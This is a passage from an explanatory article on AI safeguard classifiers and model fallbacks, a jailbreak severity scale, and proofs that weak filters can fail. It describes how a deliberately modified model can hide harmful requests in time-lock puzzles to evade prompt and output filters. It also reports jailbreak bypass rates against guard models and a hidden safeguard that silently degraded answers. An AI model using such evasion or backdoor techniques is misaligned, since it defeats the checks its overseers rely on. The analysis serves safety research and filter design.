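| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, studying how existing malware works | Allow, apart from false positives |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders need the same help. Anthropic acknowledges that, in the high-risk category, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with what authorisation. The request may look the same in both cases, so a better classifier wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic plans to rely on checking users' identities, which might solve it.

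Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can already find, because defenders benefit from fixing them, but it wants to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. When a competitor releases a stronger model, some requests should therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. The classifier also has to classify each request before anyone knows what flaws the code contains, so it can only estimate how hard they will be to find.

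The list is unusually detailed, and a developer can use it to dispute a block. If a debugging request falls back to Opus, for example, the developer can cite the published rule that says such requests should be allowed. Developers can't do this for a blocked scan of a public system, because Anthropic has said it will allow some of these requests and block others.

### A draft severity scale for jailbreaks

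The June order also showed that companies and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

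A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: for how many different attack tasks does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

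If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The severity would have been high if a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could. The same discovery today would represent zero capability gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

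This is a sensible way to measure the added risk from one model, but it can hide growth in the combined risk from all models. As more companies release models that can find serious flaws, a jailbreak of any one of them will score lower. The discoverability score also depends on whether the finder keeps the technique confidential. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero, while an otherwise identical public one gets the full score.

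According to Anthropic, the June bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would presumably rate CJS-0. Yet it led to an order that kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. The government was either more worried than Anthropic thought it should be or applying a different standard. The scale can help settle such disagreements only if governments accept both its criteria and someone's measurement of how much capability a bypass adds.

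### Changes in August and September

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier after rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and in the company's tests biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so Anthropic didn't recommend the model for professional biology research. By then, the fallback model for biology was the newer Claude Opus 5.

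If the new classifier misses nothing important, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary under the revised rules. But raising the threshold and accepting more misses would also have reduced fallbacks. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones. It says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful content, but it hasn't published miss rates from before and after the change, which would show how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification.

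Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic reported that its newest cyber safeguards had 60% fewer false positives than before, but again did not give the false-positive rate itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the release as a response to customers' concerns. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model, the company kept separate public and restricted versions, with extra safeguards on the public one. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 on cyber risks, though less often than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

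According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, updated in the autumn, users now see a notice explaining the switch and a label identifying the model that wrote the answer. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback if the message that caused the first one is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation and they can edit the message.

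The notice is less helpful when the user didn't write the text that caused the block. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user who asks for a summary of a long document may not know which passage set off the classifier.

### What fallbacks did to outside tests

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% describes its customers' sessions as a whole. Outsiders who tested the model on science questions and long technical tasks got very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their findings during the June suspension. The last row here is an estimate from the scores that it reports:

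| Measured by | What was measured | Share that fell back or that the safeguards refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Evaluators of Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Questions in GPQA Diamond | 38–44% |

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers had to choose between counting the answers Opus 4.8 gave when Fable 5 refused, which shows what a customer with fallback gets, and treating every refusal as a failure. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, did both. The two methods produced similar scores on its overall index, 75.14% and 74.92%. But on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when fallback answers counted, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

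If both scores come from the same run, they also show roughly how many questions the classifiers blocked. The 37.6-point difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly, so they blocked at most 44.4%. Opus therefore answered at least about 85% of the blocked questions correctly, which supports Anthropic's claim that a fallback is much better for users than a refusal.

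The 2025 classifiers for chemical weapons wrongly flagged 26% of GPQA questions. The higher figure for Fable 5 doesn't necessarily mean that its classifiers were less accurate. Anthropic had set them to cover most of biology and chemistry, including ordinary exam questions, so they largely worked as specified.

The results on Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and 17.6% of those in which Opus took over some or all of the work. The blocked tasks may simply have been harder. The combined score was 22.0%, which would fit if Opus had been involved in about 15% of the tasks:

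0.85 × 22.8 + 0.15 × 17.6 ≈ 22.0.

With the reported 35%, the combined score would be about 21.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and switches differently, or given some tasks more weight. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on the full set, so the safeguards were probably not the only reason Fable 5 came second to it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, didn't test the model at all because of another safeguard. Anthropic required every customer to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests, and the foundation refused to expose its private questions. The Decoder reports that Microsoft also restricted the model internally because of the storage rule, and that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers avoid the requirement while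 it prepared a system that stores the data under the customer's control.

The outside tests predate the August update, so the current fallback rates are probably lower. A more lasting problem is that no public test measured the underlying model by itself, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. Outsiders could test what customers received from Fable 5, but to judge whether the safeguards were necessary, they would have needed to test the model without them.

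When a visible safeguard switched models, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers could search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The original safeguard on AI development would have left no such entry. A test of how well Fable 5 builds training software would have mixed its best work with deliberately weakened answers, and the tester couldn't have told them apart.

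### Secrecy and notice

Anthropic has to decide separately whether to publish its rules, announce each block and reveal the threshold. It made different choices for different safeguards:

| | Cyber classifiers | AI development, at launch | AI development, after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules published | In detail, after the July return | In a few sentences | In a few sentences |
| Each block announced | Yes | No | Yes |
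| Threshold revealed | No | No | No |

There is a strong case for keeping the threshold secret, because classifier scores would help criminals just as they helped Anthropic's government testers. An ordinary user gains little from learning that a request scored 0.62 against a limit of 0.60. Publishing the rules is less risky if they describe broad activities, as the cyber list does, and it also lets users plan their work around them.

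Whether to announce each block is the hardest choice, because a notice helps both honest users and attackers. Anthropic was right that attackers can learn from notices, since someone who gets a clear yes or no after every attempt will make progress faster than someone who has to judge whether an answer is slightly worse than it should be.

But hiding the block is probably least effective against rival laboratories, which Anthropic was most worried about. They can run the code they receive, compare it with another model's and notice that something is wrong. Students and small research groups are less likely to have the time or money to do that, and more likely to trust the answer.

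A hidden mistake also does more harm than a visible one, so a hidden safeguard can do more damage even if its false positive rate is much lower. Suppose a visible safeguard makes ten mistakes for every one that a hidden safeguard makes. If users spend a minute resending a request after each visible mistake, they lose ten minutes in total. If the hidden mistake sends someone looking for the cause of a failed experiment for half a working day, that person loses about four hours.

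Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. A notice let a journalist discover that Fable 5 was blocking a question about protein. Nobody could have confidently reported a similar mistake by the hidden safeguard, so even Anthropic would have had difficulty checking its expectation of very few false positives.

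As a compromise, the software engineer Addy Osmani proposed keeping the mechanism secret but giving users a simple signal when the system handles a request differently. Anthropic now does roughly this. It also discourages probing by keeping records that can reveal repeated attempts, and it charges for some blocked requests, partly to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

By September, Anthropic ranked AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. If that unpublished ranking is right, a visible safeguard on AI development can be fairly precise after a few months of work, so hiding the safeguard in June mainly let Anthropic release the model earlier. Anthropic could instead have launched with a visible but overly broad classifier, as it did for biology, and narrowed it later.

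## A proof that some filters must fail

A guardrail may still have a way past it when red-teamers fail to find one, so theorists have asked whether a filter outside the model could ever stop every harmful request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can do this, provided certain cryptographic assumptions hold. They presented a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026.

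### The theorem for prompt filters

The theorem applies to any model and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. In every such case, someone could build a modified version of the model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no fast filter can tell those prompts from the harmless ones.

The formal version limits how much computing each party can do. Here λ is the security parameter (roughly the length of the cryptographic keys), t is a number of computing steps, and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

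| Party | Computing steps |
|---|---|
| G, which writes harmless prompts | Polynomial in λ, per token |
| G′, which writes the adversarial prompts | Polynomial in λ, per token |
| M, the original model | At most about t per token |
| M′, the modified model | About t times a polynomial in λ, per token |
| F, the filter | Far fewer than t^ε |

The filter's developers may train it on real data and query the model during training. Once in use, the filter gets the prompt but not the model's weights or activations.

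The theorem states that for every such G and M there exist a G′ and an M′ with three properties, for every request m in a set of harmful requests:

1. When M′ receives a prompt from G′(m), it answers almost exactly as M would answer m itself.
2. When M′ receives a harmless prompt from G, it behaves exactly like M, except with a probability of at most λ^(−c).
3. For every filter F within the limit, |Pr(F flags a prompt from G′(m)) − Pr(F flags a prompt from G)| ≤ λ^(−c).

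The constant c is positive and can differ between the two lines. In the third property, which defines failure, the first probability is the filter's recall on the adversarial prompts and the second is its false positive rate. A filter that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts will therefore catch barely more than 0.1% of the adversarial ones. A filter could catch all the adversarial prompts only by blocking nearly all the harmless ones too.

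The theorem gives no value for ε, which makes it hard to apply to a particular guard model. If t were 10^12, an ε of 0.9 would cover filters that use less than about a sixteenth of the model's computation, while an ε of 0.5 would cover only those that use less than a millionth. The hidden request also has to be very short. Its length in bits grows only with the logarithm of λ, so it can identify an item in a list that M′ already has, but it can't contain long instructions.

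### Why a fast filter can't tell

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. These are quick to make but slow to solve. In their version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes.

Suppose that n is 77, r is 2 and t is 10. The solver has to go through ten squarings, one after another:

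2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16.

The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and so can replace the exponent 2^10 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. This shortcut saves an enormous amount of work when the primes are hundreds of digits long and t is large. Extra processors don't help the solver much, because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

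G′ locks the harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in text with almost the same statistical properties as a harmless prompt. M′ checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves any that it finds and answers the request. If a fast filter could recognise these prompts, it could also distinguish a puzzle from random digits without solving it. The cryptographic assumption rules that out, so no such filter exists.

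These prompts would have no effect on an ordinary model, because it doesn't search prompts for hidden puzzles. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived.

### Output filters

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it sees both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filtering is easy if harm is easy to recognise in the text. Their first theorem doesn't rule this out, because M′ answers the hidden request in plain language. An output filter that can recognise instructions for a bomb could still block them.

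Their second theorem is about answers whose harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A function H gives each answer a harm score, which represents what happens when someone acts on the answer. Computing H may take far more time than the model or filter has.

For every model M, prompt x and measure H, the theorem says that there are a modified model M′ and a modified measure H′ such that:

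- M′ can produce answers that are harmful according to H′.
- H′ almost always agrees with H on M's answers to x.
- No filter that runs for less than about 2^(ελ) steps can tell the harmful answers from M's answers to x.

This filter can use far more computation than the model and still fail. But the theorem constructs the definition of harm as well as the model, so it doesn't show that filters must fail under a fixed definition, such as "contains a working recipe for a nerve agent".

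In the formal version, unlocking the harmful content also takes about 2^λ steps. If λ is 100, that is about 10^30 steps, more than any criminal could carry out. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, but only against weaker filters. The realistic danger is therefore a recipient who can apply more computation to an answer than the filter did.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

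Ball and colleagues prove several versions of the result, and these don't all need the same assumptions:

| What the filter does | Computation it may use | What the attacker and model share | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts | Much less than the model | No secret | RSA-based time-lock puzzles |
| Screens prompts | Any polynomial amount | A secret key | One-way functions |
| Screens prompts | Any polynomial amount | The model's public key | Public-key encryption |
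| Rewrites prompts | Any polynomial amount | A secret key | Watermarks that survive the rewriting |
| Screens answers | More than the model | No secret | RSA-based time-lock puzzles |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the attacker and model share a long enough secret, hiding a single prompt needs no cryptographic assumption.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer encryption, but the attack doesn't affect the proofs. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattices, but Ball and colleagues used a version based on RSA. They leave open whether their proof would work with any time-lock puzzle.

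Warnings from December 2026 could matter more. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. In The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*, experts warn that systems using RSA may be vulnerable. Their warnings don't establish that anyone can break RSA.

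If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, a filter could use the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker. The proofs in the first and last rows would then fail, although another kind of puzzle might fix them. The secret-key version would still hold as long as some one-way function exists. It doesn't depend on a particular cipher, so the attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) doesn't affect it either. The public-key version could use encryption that isn't based on factoring.

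### Meaning, codes and harmless pieces

An earlier argument, from *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), needs no cryptographic assumptions. It starts from Rice's theorem, the computer science result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This limit would apply to a filter that had to recognise every program that acts as malware.

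Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter can also block any program that it can't verify, though this produces more false positives. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect classifier for all programs, but it doesn't show how many mistakes a filter will make on the programs people actually request.

Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. If a user and a model can agree on any code, every harmless sentence could be the coded form of a harmful one, so a filter that doesn't know the code must either allow everything or block everything. But some codes would make the model unnecessary. If a user's codebook turns "Have a nice day" into a dangerous recipe, the user already has the recipe. The argument is more worrying for ordinary encryption, where the key doesn't contain any of the answer.

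One response is to block text that looks encoded, but Anthropic's developers have seen ordinary commit hashes set off the company's filters. Ball and colleagues show with their construction that a hidden message doesn't have to look encoded.

The third argument is that a user can split a harmful task into harmless pieces. Ransomware, for example, can consist of functions that are harmless individually, and a user could request them in separate conversations. Even a filter that judged every request correctly would let them all through. Giving the filter access to the model's activations wouldn't help, because no single conversation has to reveal the purpose.

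The user still has to know how to combine the pieces, which limits how much the model helps a novice. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic's 30-day storage of prompts for Fable 5 is one such measure. It addresses the problem better than a stricter filter on each message would, but users lose some privacy.

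### What the theorem means for deployed filters

In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state that the theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model is already vulnerable to jailbreaks. M′ is a new model built around M. The theorem is therefore most relevant to an operator who puts a filter around a model from a developer it doesn't trust. A company that guards its own model has less reason to expect a deliberately hidden mode, though training could produce unexpected behaviour.

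The theorem also gives no failure rate for real filters. Ball and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and two small guard models. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through, and ShieldGemma 79%. Combined with the results for output filtering, these figures imply that about 20–23% of the prompts got past Llama Guard at both stages, and 66–71% got past ShieldGemma. Some of the answers that passed may have been harmless.

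When the researchers disguised the prompts, Llama Guard let 66–88% through and ShieldGemma 78–92%, depending on the disguise. They present this as support for the theorem, but the filters also received the original prompts in readable form, so a lack of computing power can't explain why they missed them. The experiment shows that these two filters were easy to confuse, which is a different weakness from the one in the proof.

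In practice, a model can understand inputs that its filter cannot, even when no cryptography is involved. WildGuard, for example, would give a chatbot that reads Tamil well almost no protection in that language. An operator can look for such gaps by testing the filter on every language and format the model can handle.

Making attacks harder can still be useful despite the theorem. G′ can write its prompts with little effort because someone has already built M′ to follow them. An attacker who faces an ordinary model has to find a weakness first. On a better-defended system, this took UK AISI's testers hours instead of minutes.

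### Checks inside the model

The theorem applies to filters that have only the prompt and relatively little computing time. A probe has neither limit, because it reads activations the model has already computed. Once M′ has unlocked a harmful request and started to act on it, the request must affect those activations, and a probe that uses little compute might be able to detect it.

However, Google's probes examine only the prompt, so they would finish too early if a model unlocked the request while writing its answer. Anthropic's probe keeps checking as the model writes.

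Even a well-timed probe might miss the request. Probes learn from examples, and someone who builds a model to evade filters could also make it represent harmful requests in a way that the examples don't cover. Google's selected probe missed 42% of adaptive attacks on a model that was not designed to evade it. Safety training, which changes the model itself, offers no guarantee either. Ball and colleagues report that Fairoze and colleagues (2025), inspired by the theorem, got harmful answers from production models by Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral.

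The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that attackers might still fool such a filter, and that its developers would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Ball and colleagues raise a related objection to Bengio and colleagues' (2025) proposal to monitor other systems with a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the monitor has to be as intelligent as the system it guards. One possible answer is that the untrusted system can act in the world, while the monitor only has to judge that system's proposals.

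Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. This goes further than their proof, which shows that, for some models, external filters much weaker than the model fail. The proof doesn't show that every model needs an equally powerful filter, or that such a filter would be enough.

They also argue that government auditors should have access to a model's internals, such as its weights. The second property in their theorem, that M′ behaves like M on almost every harmless prompt, supports this. An auditor who tested M′ only with ordinary questions would probably never trigger its hidden mode. With the weights, the auditor could at least look for that mode, but would still need a method that can recognise it.
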